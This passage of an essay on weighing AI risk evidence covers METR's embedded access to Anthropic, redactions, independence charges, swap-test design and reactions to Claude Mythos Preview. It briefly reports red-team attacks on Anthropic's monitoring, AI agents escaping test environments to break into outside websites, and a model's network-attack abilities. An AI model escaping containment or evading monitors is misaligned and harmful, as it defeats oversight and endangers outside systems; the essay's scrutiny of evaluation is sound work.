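Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. A firm's honesty depended on who had hired it and whether anyone would check, so no one could say simply whether a particular firm was honest.

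The researchers changed the rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI risk, because technicians can measure the same chimney again a few weeks later. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that way, so repeat checks of AI evaluators would have to focus on narrower claims, such as whether a monitoring system catches a planted attempt to evade it.

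### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic chose METR, much as plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, but METR takes no fee. The terms between Anthropic and METR changed considerably during the autumn of 2026.

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October 20 review of the misalignment section under the older terms, which let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing. After Anthropic saw the draft, METR made minor changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change any of its conclusions.

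A veto can distort the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose half of an evaluator's reviews are unfavourable and the developer blocks half of those. Two-thirds of the published reviews will then be favourable, and readers won't know about the blocked ones unless the evaluator is free to mention them. Anthropic's decision not to use its veto in October counts in its favour, but that review agreed with Anthropic's rating.

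Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company explained that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it would let outside evaluators see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. A Ukrainian news article, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. According to the article, Anthropic gave up its veto and can redact only within narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, but may not reveal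 what Anthropic removed.

These terms are much better for readers than the old ones. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and no other outside organisation in METR's area of work appears to have the access needed to check METR's conclusions.

### The assessment of November 5

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows what deep access can achieve and how much of the benefit a developer can withhold from the public. METR sought to estimate how much faster Anthropic now improves its models and how much of the change comes from AI doing research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing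 and AI use.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help other companies speed up their AI development. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

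*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR said the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

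That reason is plausible. If AI is dangerous partly because companies are racing, publishing instructions for going faster would increase the danger. But the same reason would also justify redacting a great deal, since almost any detailed explanation of why a company's research has sped up could help a competitor. Anthropic's power to redact "any non-public information" from this assessment was wider than the power it described on October 15. METR began the work in August, before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

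Readers can still examine part of the case. METR published an analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. A reader who does not trust METR's private reading of the evidence could therefore accept that progress has probably sped up, but not that it has doubled.

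Even this part relies on Anthropic's data. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. If Anthropic's internal scores for those models were too high, METR's estimate would be too high as well, however independent its staff were.

But METR found a difference that only someone who had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report could have found. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". The public sentence was not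 false, but it gave readers a more reassuring impression than the private text did.

### The charge that METR is not independent

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators such as METR inside AI companies and compared the idea to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. The essay makes four main charges about METR's ties and resources, each of which readers can check to some extent.

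The first concerns friendship. Gyges quotes METR's statement that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the legal standard of independence for accountants, METR as an organisation would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. The ties are not in dispute, but the number of people on a given review who have them matters more than the general statement and is harder to establish. METR says on its website that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses in its assessments any that remain.

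Gyges's second charge is that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which those companies sell use of their models. METR confirms that it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Bot Mutiny reports that in the November assessment METR mostly used them to analyse data. Free use of a model is hard to avoid when testing it, and METR can't keep the tokens as cash. But they save METR money it would otherwise have to raise, and a developer could stop supplying them.

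The funding links are more complicated. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving, a large grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Anthropic investors. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. As Open Philanthropy, the organisation funded the Alignment Research Center. METR began there and left in 2023 to become a separate nonprofit, as its own announcements confirm.

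Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but says METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects the parties understood in advance where the money would go, but admits having no proof. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments. If the RAND grant was part of that sum, it made up about a seventh. METR names more than a dozen other funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, and says it cannot accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. As stated, that rule doesn't cover investors, so it would not exclude the kind of link Gyges describes.

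Gyges's last criticism of METR's resources is that it is too small. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, and Gyges thought very few of them worked directly on evaluations. METR's website now lists 25 technical staff, more than a reader of the essay would expect, though not all of them evaluate models. Six people inside a company with thousands of employees still cannot follow everything it does. This is a good reason to doubt that METR would discover a problem Anthropic had missed or was hiding, but it does not suggest that METR would misreport what it found.

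Gyges also objects that bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic could ask METR to leave. Anthropic gave up its veto a month after the essay appeared, which answers part of this objection, but it did not give METR any power to stay. METR wrote about its October 2025 review that its practices would not stand up to a developer trying to game them.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial requirements, apart from the tokens. Its operational independence is debatable because it cannot do this work unless Anthropic gives it access.

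### Comparing the charge with METR's findings

These charges give reasons to expect mistakes in METR's reviews, but none of them identifies one. A reader who rejects METR's conclusions on that basis alone is judging them by METR's reputation rather than its evidence, just as other readers judge a developer's safety evidence by the reputation of its leaders. METR has published enough for readers to check its record for the mistakes they would expect if the charges were right.

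METR has published findings that an evaluator set up to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. In March, after spending three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, METR announced that it had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and also found several. The two exercises are not a controlled comparison, but they give no sign that METR goes easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI.

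A milder form of the charge is harder to rule out. METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating every time, and criticism of a survey does little damage to a company whose overall rating survives. A deferential evaluator might be strict about methods and lenient about the conclusion, but an honest one might produce the same record if the risk really was low.

Suppose an independent evaluator would produce this mixture of verdicts 40 percent of the time and a deferential one 20 percent of the time. The record then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of independence, and a reader who began with a 50 percent suspicion that the evaluator was deferential should lower it to 33 percent. Different guesses would give a different figure, but it is hard to think of reasonable ones that would settle whether the evaluator is independent.

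It is also unclear whether Anthropic would rather have kept the November findings quiet. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold in July, a less comfortable conclusion than the company's own. But rapid progress makes Anthropic's models look impressive, and it fits Amodei's public argument that the industry should slow down. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

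Some people suspect METR and similar organisations of the opposite bias. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. Those ties might lead an evaluator to exaggerate danger, while friendship with Anthropic's staff might lead it to play danger down. A reader who blames the ties for alarming findings and the friendship for reassuring ones can dismiss everything METR publishes. To avoid this, readers should decide which way the bias is likely to run before looking at the result.

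Some evidence counts against the first suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR lists among its technical staff, had predicted that AI would speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's staff had simply found what they expected, they would have reported a smaller number.

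How much METR's ties should count depends on which of its conclusions a reader is judging. The ties don't matter for its criticism of the survey in Anthropic's February report, because anyone can check that criticism. They do matter for the November estimate, which METR based partly on evidence that readers can't examine and that METR found open to several interpretations. Readers can reasonably discount that estimate somewhat because of METR's ties, but they have no such reason to discount the May review.

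### Remedies

Some proposals would make evaluators less dependent on developers, while others would make their work easier to check.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators. The letter calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1.

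Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in that standard. It does not cover recent jobs at a developer or a pending offer of one. It is lenient about family and friends, and it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also cannot address an evaluator's fear that it won't be invited back after an unfavourable review. Bak-Coleman concludes that the standard makes captured evaluations look independent. The gaps alone don't support that conclusion, because evaluators may not have the conflicts that the standard permits. But evaluators could easily close several of the gaps, for instance by publishing each reviewer's past employers and current job applications.

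Random assignment would address the fear about invitations. If a third party drew the evaluator's name for each new model, an evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing the developer. Gujarat had enough audit firms for this to work, whereas only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Even a draw between three evaluators would take the choice away from the developer. It would not correct biases that all three share, and Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members are linked to the AI industry through the same wealthy donors and the movement of staff.

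Pooled fees are meant to solve the problem of evaluators' financial conflicts of interest. Evaluators currently disagree about how to fund their work. METR refuses payment and relies on donations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they do in more established industries. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows donations from developers' employees and discloses the totals. In 2025, Transluce received 32 percent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees.

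Transluce deserves credit for publishing figures that could draw criticism, but a third of its income could shrink if Anthropic did badly. If every developer paid into a common fund under a fixed formula, the fund could pay evaluators a flat fee and buy their tokens. No evaluator would then depend on one company's staff or goodwill. The fund could also copy Gujarat's bonus for accuracy, but only for claims that someone can retest. The people running the fund would need the same scrutiny, because they would decide which evaluators qualified for the money.

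Government testers can have powers that a company cannot withdraw, which Gyges says METR lacks. They also answer to politicians, who may want to attract AI investment or look tough on technology companies. Some have ties to private evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute funds METR and partners with it, so agreement between the two is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators.

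Rival evaluators help most when they examine the same question. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, but if each takes a different subject, none of them will check METR's work. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. Such reports would be especially useful for judgments as uncertain as the November estimate. But each additional team with deep access is another way secrets could leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

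Publishing raw results would help more than any of these changes, because readers who can see the evidence need little trust in either the evaluator or the developer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made a similar point, that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access. For released models, evaluators can often publish the test and let others run it. For internal research data, full publication might help competitors, and Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions in order to get the assessment at all. He also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

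Anthropic could also publish the redacted evidence after a delay, once it no longer gave competitors much help. It would be quicker to show the same private data to a second team that shares neither METR's funders nor its social circle, and ask for that team's own estimate before it sees METR's. If the second estimate was also about two, readers would have much less reason to care about METR's social ties.

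## Testing whether experts and journalists followed the evidence

Most people never open a risk report or an outside review of one. They hear what an expert or a journalist made of it, and have to work out whether that person weighed the evidence or only the company behind it. Three questions about the verdict help:

- Does it cite evidence that could have come out otherwise?
- Would it survive a change of name?
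- Did it move when new evidence arrived?

A test score or a search of a company's logs can support a verdict because the score could have been lower and the search could have found more incidents. The remark that an announcement "smells" of marketing is about as likely if the announcement is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it provides almost no evidence, however many people repeat it.

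A reader can test an argument by replacing the developer's name with another's and seeing whether it still applies. The objection that a survey's lowest answer option was too broad would apply to any company, while "I have watched this man for years" applies only to the company he leads. Sometimes two companies make similar claims within weeks of each other, which lets readers check whether a commentator treated them alike.

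How far a commentator's verdict should move depends on the strength of the new evidence and on how confident the commentator already was. Suppose a test result is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A commentator who gave the claim a 50 percent chance of being true should move to 80 percent after seeing the result. One who was already at 95 percent should move only to about 99 percent, so a small change isn't always a sign of stubbornness.

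A person can pass all three tests and still be wrong, because good evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion. A careless person can also guess right.

### Designing a swap test

Researchers can use a swap test to check whether a developer's name affects how people judge its evidence. They give the same evidence to comparable judges under different developers' names and compare the verdicts.

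Suppose they recruit safety specialists, split them at random into two groups, and give everyone one risk report. One group believes it comes from developer A and the other from developer B. Each specialist rates from 0 to 100 how well the report supports its conclusion. Ratings within a group typically have a standard deviation of about 20 points. The researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point difference (the test's power), and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the name has no effect. The number of people they need in each group is:

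n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 8² ≈ 98

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Detecting a 4-point difference would take four times as many people, about 392 in each group. With 98 in each group, the researchers would miss a true 4-point difference about 70 percent of the time, so finding no difference would not show that names have no influence.

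With the same 196 people, the researchers can also test whether judges rate a stronger version of the report higher. They can write a weaker version, with the best test removed, and form four groups of 49, one for each combination of name and version. They can then compare the two names, and the two versions, with 98 people on each side.

A study needs a different number of participants if it asks them some weeks beforehand what they think of a company's leaders and then compares admirers with critics. If the company's name raises admirers' ratings by 8 points and lowers critics' by 8, the effects differ by 16 points, and 196 people, half admirers and half critics, are enough to detect that difference. If the name affects only the admirers, the difference is 8 points, and detecting it takes about 785 people.

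Few fields have that many specialists available. Researchers could instead ask each specialist to rate two reports, one under each name, and swap the names for half the specialists. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 49 people are enough. But people who see both names may guess the study's purpose, as the American doctors in the drug-funding experiment could have. Participants also must not recognise the reports, and the researchers must tell them afterwards which name was false.

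An 8-point difference would not by itself prove that anyone had made a mistake. If the report leaves out logs and failed tests, readers who trust the developer to different degrees can reasonably reach different conclusions, as in the earlier worked example.

The researchers can separate the two explanations by including questions that can be answered from the report alone, such as whether a conclusion follows from a survey. If the name affects those answers, that is an error. For the other questions, the researchers can show both groups the missing material and ask again. Any part of the gap that then disappears came from the missing evidence, and the rest needs another explanation.

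### First reactions to Claude Mythos Preview

The tests can still be applied to published opinions, even though nobody can check what the writer would have said if the same evidence had come from another developer. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at attacking software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies access so they could repair their own products. Anthropic claimed two kinds of progress in the announcement, in finding software flaws and in turning known flaws into working attacks.

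Some people accepted Anthropic's claims at once. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, quotes the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who called the company's decision not to release the model a "terrifying warning sign". Friedman's evidence was Anthropic's announcement and that decision, so he could have written the same column if the claims had been exaggerated.

Others dismissed it just as quickly. Two days after the announcement, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun called the episode "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that OpenAI's chief executive compared the offer to selling someone a bomb shelter after threatening to drop the bomb. His charge of fear-based marketing is hard to defend if OpenAI's name replaces Anthropic's, because OpenAI had itself announced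 that a model was too dangerous for general release.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus responded to Anthropic's Mythos announcement in two posts. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a friend in cybersecurity who had not read all the write-ups but thought the claim "smells overhyped". The later *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* gave reasons that others could check: one demonstration had a standard protection switched off, freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and the model was only incrementally better than recent ones. Readers learned much more from the second post, whether or not its conclusion was right.

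Marcus also passed on another friend's view that nobody could separate real concern from fear used as marketing. That may be true of motives, but outsiders could measure a model's ability to break into a test network, and that ability does not depend on why the company talked about it.

Newport thought the progress was incremental too, partly because Mythos scored 83.1 percent on a security benchmark where Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6. The scores are real evidence, but they can be read in more than one way. The gain was about 16 points, which also means the failure rate fell by about half, from 33 percent to 17.

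### One experiment cited three times

Many sceptics relied on an experiment by AISLE, a security start-up, in which small, cheap models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Newport cited it twice, once through a researcher involved in it and once through the head of Hugging Face. A reader replied that both citations referred to the same experiment. Newport's third authority, the security specialist Bruce Schneier, had also cited AISLE, so three apparently independent findings came from a single result.

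That result was also narrower than it sounded. The same reader quoted AISLE's caveat that it had given the models the relevant code directly, often with hints. Errors are much easier to spot that way than by searching a whole codebase. AISLE sells security tools, so it also has an interest in the answer, but the caveat is a better reason for caution because readers can see exactly what it changes.

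In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) judged the company's motive separately from its models' capability. He called the announcement "very much a PR play" and said reporters were repeating it uncritically, but he accepted that the new models were capable of more sophisticated attacks. He also noted that finding a flaw and turning it into an attack are different abilities.

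### What the outside tests found

The UK AI Security Institute tested the model in April. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete a year earlier, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

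Journalists drew nearly opposite headlines from this, though the institute's own phrase was "a step up". Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* led with the completed attack. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, led with the absence of defenders and reported that the matter was still undecided. Both accounts were accurate about the part they emphasised.

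Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, since equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Mythos also finished a second simulation that no model had completed before. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that both models performed well above the institute's earlier trends.

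*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence on June 11. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The jump above the trend is therefore better established than the gap between the two models.

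According to the review, some of the disagreement arose because outsiders had tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the earlier one was close to GPT-5.5. Several benchmarks used to compare the models were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms overall and better judging which flaws were serious.

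### Who came nearer

Of the early commentators, Schneier came closest to the conclusion that Epoch AI reached two months later. Schneier treated finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate abilities, a distinction anyone could have drawn in April. Suspicion about publicity did not distort Schneier's judgment, because Schneier did not treat it as evidence about the model.

Schneier's record has some flaws. The April post and a later essay, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, both treated AISLE's experiment as a replication, which is more than it showed. In April Schneier also thought that AI could find and fix flaws more easily than it could find and exploit them, but in the later essay, in May, Schneier thought the opposite. The change may have been correct, but the essay did not include the evidence that prompted it, so readers can't tell whether it passes the third test.

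Marcus was right that the demonstrations did not show an immediate threat to well-defended systems, and partly right about cheaper models. The claim that Mythos was only incrementally better does not fit the later evidence on exploiting flaws, and LeCun's verdict fits that evidence even less. Friedman was right that something important had changed, but deserves little credit for judgment because the column relied on the company's word.

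Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. This is a defensible rule for withholding belief, and it applies equally whichever company makes the claim. But Newport also suggested that Mythos might just be Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks, which is itself a claim about the model and needs as much evidence as Anthropic's claims do.

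The podcast host Rob Wiblin accepted the announcement in an early video and argued that withholding the model was costing Anthropic enormous revenue. *Against Credulous AI Hype* objected that he had neither considered whether the model was simply not ready nor explained his revenue estimate. Schneier thought that Anthropic lacked the resources for a general release. If so, withholding the model was only weakly against Anthropic's interest. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin later put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50". He met the third test by publicly reopening a question on which he had taken a side.

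In April, Schneier and Lie (2026) argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that a technology like this model "should not be governed solely by the internal judgment of its creators". Their argument did not depend on who was right about the model. They said it applied however well-intentioned the creators were, so admirers and critics of Anthropic's leaders could both accept it.

Events since then have not supported the most extreme reactions. Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, reports that the security industry had made widespread changes by October, which suggests that something significant did happen in April. But the internet-wide disaster that commentators predicted from a newly found flaw in October did not happen. Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, doubted that precautions were the reason, because so many neglected websites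 had remained exposed. One false alarm is weak evidence about Mythos, but failed predictions of catastrophe should count when judging the people who make them.

### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

The warnings of September 2026 were broader and harder to test. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. Four leading American companies endorsed a possible pause in development. Much of the coverage was about why they had spoken.

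ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, discussed what the companies had to gain, citing the coming midterm elections and their plans to go public. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, an Axios report, Olson (2026) described the charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. White House adviser David Sacks and investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage.

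Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that experts outside the companies were just as worried, that the leaders had said the same things before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be foolish ones. The arguments on the two sides bear on different questions:

| Argument | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| The companies are about to sell shares | Motive |
| New rules would protect the leading companies | Motive, and whether the rules are wise |
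| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Motive and priorities |
| The leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies | Sincerity |
| Warnings damage the companies' image | Motive |
| Experts outside the companies are as worried | Truth, if they have evidence of their own |
| AI agents have broken into outside systems | Truth |

A motive can make a company's warning useless as evidence of danger, but it can't make it evidence of safety. If the company would warn of danger whether or not the danger was real, its warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, and readers should return to their earlier estimate of the danger. To go below that, they would need a reason to think that companies warn more often when there is no danger. Neither the share sales nor regulatory capture provides such a reason.

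Regulatory capture can also occur when the danger is real. Licensing rules for medicines protect large drug companies from small ones, but some medicines are in fact poisonous. An accusation of capture is a good reason to check the proposed rules for clauses that would exclude rivals. The investor Gavin Baker separated sincerity from commercial benefit, telling readers that Anthropic's chief executive was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for his business.

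Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from dangers that already exist, such as military uses of AI. Her argument is about where to direct attention, so it could be right even if the warnings are entirely true.

Alexander's point about outside experts is more relevant to the truth, and it works like an unplanned swap test. If people who don't share a company's interest in a claim also make that claim, the interest can't explain why they make it. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

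The survey shows that many outsiders are worried, but Alexander gives no comparable figure for company staff to support the phrase "just as concerned." The answers were also forecasts from 2024, so they can't confirm anything the companies learned from their models in 2026. Researchers who read the same papers may also share the same mistakes.

Alexander also describes people who gave up money so that they could speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it. A sacrifice like that is good evidence of sincerity and suggests that the person found the case convincing as an insider, but outsiders can't learn from it what the case was.

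Of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are alarmed about AI and LeCun is not. Alexander mentions that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. If pointing to a company's interests doesn't refute Anthropic's warnings, it doesn't refute LeCun's reassurance either.

Alexander's argument from history is convincing that Dario Amodei's concern about AI is sincere, and not invented to sell Claude. Alexander reproduces part of a 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence, years before Anthropic existed, and a 2017 interview about the risk of a race between companies. But a belief that someone already held in 2013 can't have come from tests of models built in 2026. The better the evidence that the leaders have always thought this, the less readers can learn from their opinion alone about what the latest models have done,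 and the more they need the test results and incident records.

The marketing value of Anthropic's warnings is uncertain. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, points out that airlines long ago stopped advertising their safety because it made passengers think of crashes. On this account, Anthropic's warnings reassure engineers, business customers and investors but frighten the public. If so, it is hard to say whether they serve the company's interest overall.

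The Associated Press story did contain evidence on whether the danger was real. It reported that AI agents from leading companies had gotten out of their test environments and broken into outside websites. This counts as evidence because the agents could have stayed contained, and outsiders recorded some of these events. The events show that the companies have had trouble containing their agents, but not that AI is likely to destroy humanity. Reporters are right to ask about motives, but the answer doesn't establish whether the danger is real.

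On September 16, Marcus (2026) returned to the subject in *Sam Altman says trust me*, rejecting a reassurance from Altman, another from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that AI was probably more dangerous than nuclear war. Some of the objections were about character, such as having "zero confidence" that Altman would do the right thing, but others were about evidence. Marcus noted that OpenAI had released a model that was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war are based on real explosions, while Sanders's comparison had no such basis. Marcus demanded evidence from an alarmed politician as well as from two executives, which is a good sign that the standard doesn't depend on who makes the claim.

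### The AI Safety Index

Some experts give their verdicts as grades. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. OpenAI had 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored below 1.

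Seven outside specialists graded the companies using evidence sheets that named each company and drew mostly on public documents, news reports and safety benchmarks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that only five of the nine companies had answered the institute's survey. The institute acknowledges a larger limitation, that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A high grade is therefore no reason to believe a company's unsupported statements, because the grade already depends on assuming they are true.

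Each reviewer graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers agreed. Their published comments show at least one disagreement. Where a company had no whistleblowing policy and no known complaints, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of reported incidents. With so few graders, one person's grade can noticeably change the average. If five people grade an area and one changes a B to a D, the average falls by 0.4 points, more than the step from a C+ to a C.

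Some grades deliberately include opinions of a company's leaders. One indicator covers whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another covers how they treat staff who raise concerns. Both are fair to grade in an index of company conduct. But anyone who uses the overall grade to decide whether to believe a risk report is already relying partly on the leaders' reputation, and would count it twice by also considering it separately.

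A halo effect would make a company's grades in different areas more alike than the facts justify. Converted into points, the published grades in five of the six areas correlate with one another at 0.85 to 0.97. Grades in the sixth area, Current Harms, which relies most on standard benchmarks, correlate with the others at only 0.60 to 0.79.

A halo effect could produce that pattern, but so could real differences between the companies. A company with a large safety staff will tend to do better at testing, planning and publishing, and a company that publishes almost nothing will score badly in every area that depends on documents. Nine companies are also too few to conclude much from correlations.

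The reviewers' treatment of military work is a more specific reason to look closer. The index describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having dropped earlier bans on military uses, and xAI and Mistral as seeking defence work, but it says reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They may have had a good reason, since press reports had linked Anthropic's model to a strike on a school in Iran. But xAI's commitment to military deployment "without ideological constraints" also seems worth weighing. Some reviewers may have judged Anthropic more harshly because it presents itself as the careful company.

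Reviewers may also have a low opinion of the whole industry. The Future of Life Institute quotes one reviewer, David Krueger, calling the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". His comment might accurately summarize the evidence, or it might reflect an attitude that leads him to give every company a lower grade.

If seven reviewers saw one set of company names and seven others saw another, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 points or more out of 100, given the spread of ratings assumed earlier. The institute could learn more by hiding the names where that is easy to do. For example, a second panel could grade the text of each whistleblowing policy without knowing which company it came from. If its grades matched those of the reviewers who saw the names, a halo effect on that indicator would be unlikely. If Anthropic's policy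 scored lower or xAI's scored higher without the names, the institute would have found a halo effect.

It could also publish the individual grades by indicator, without the reviewers' names. Several indicators record simple facts, such as whether a company signed a particular set of commitments. On these, a reviewer should give two companies with the same facts the same grade, and a consistent gap would be hard to explain except by the companies' names.

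## Testing whether regulators followed the evidence

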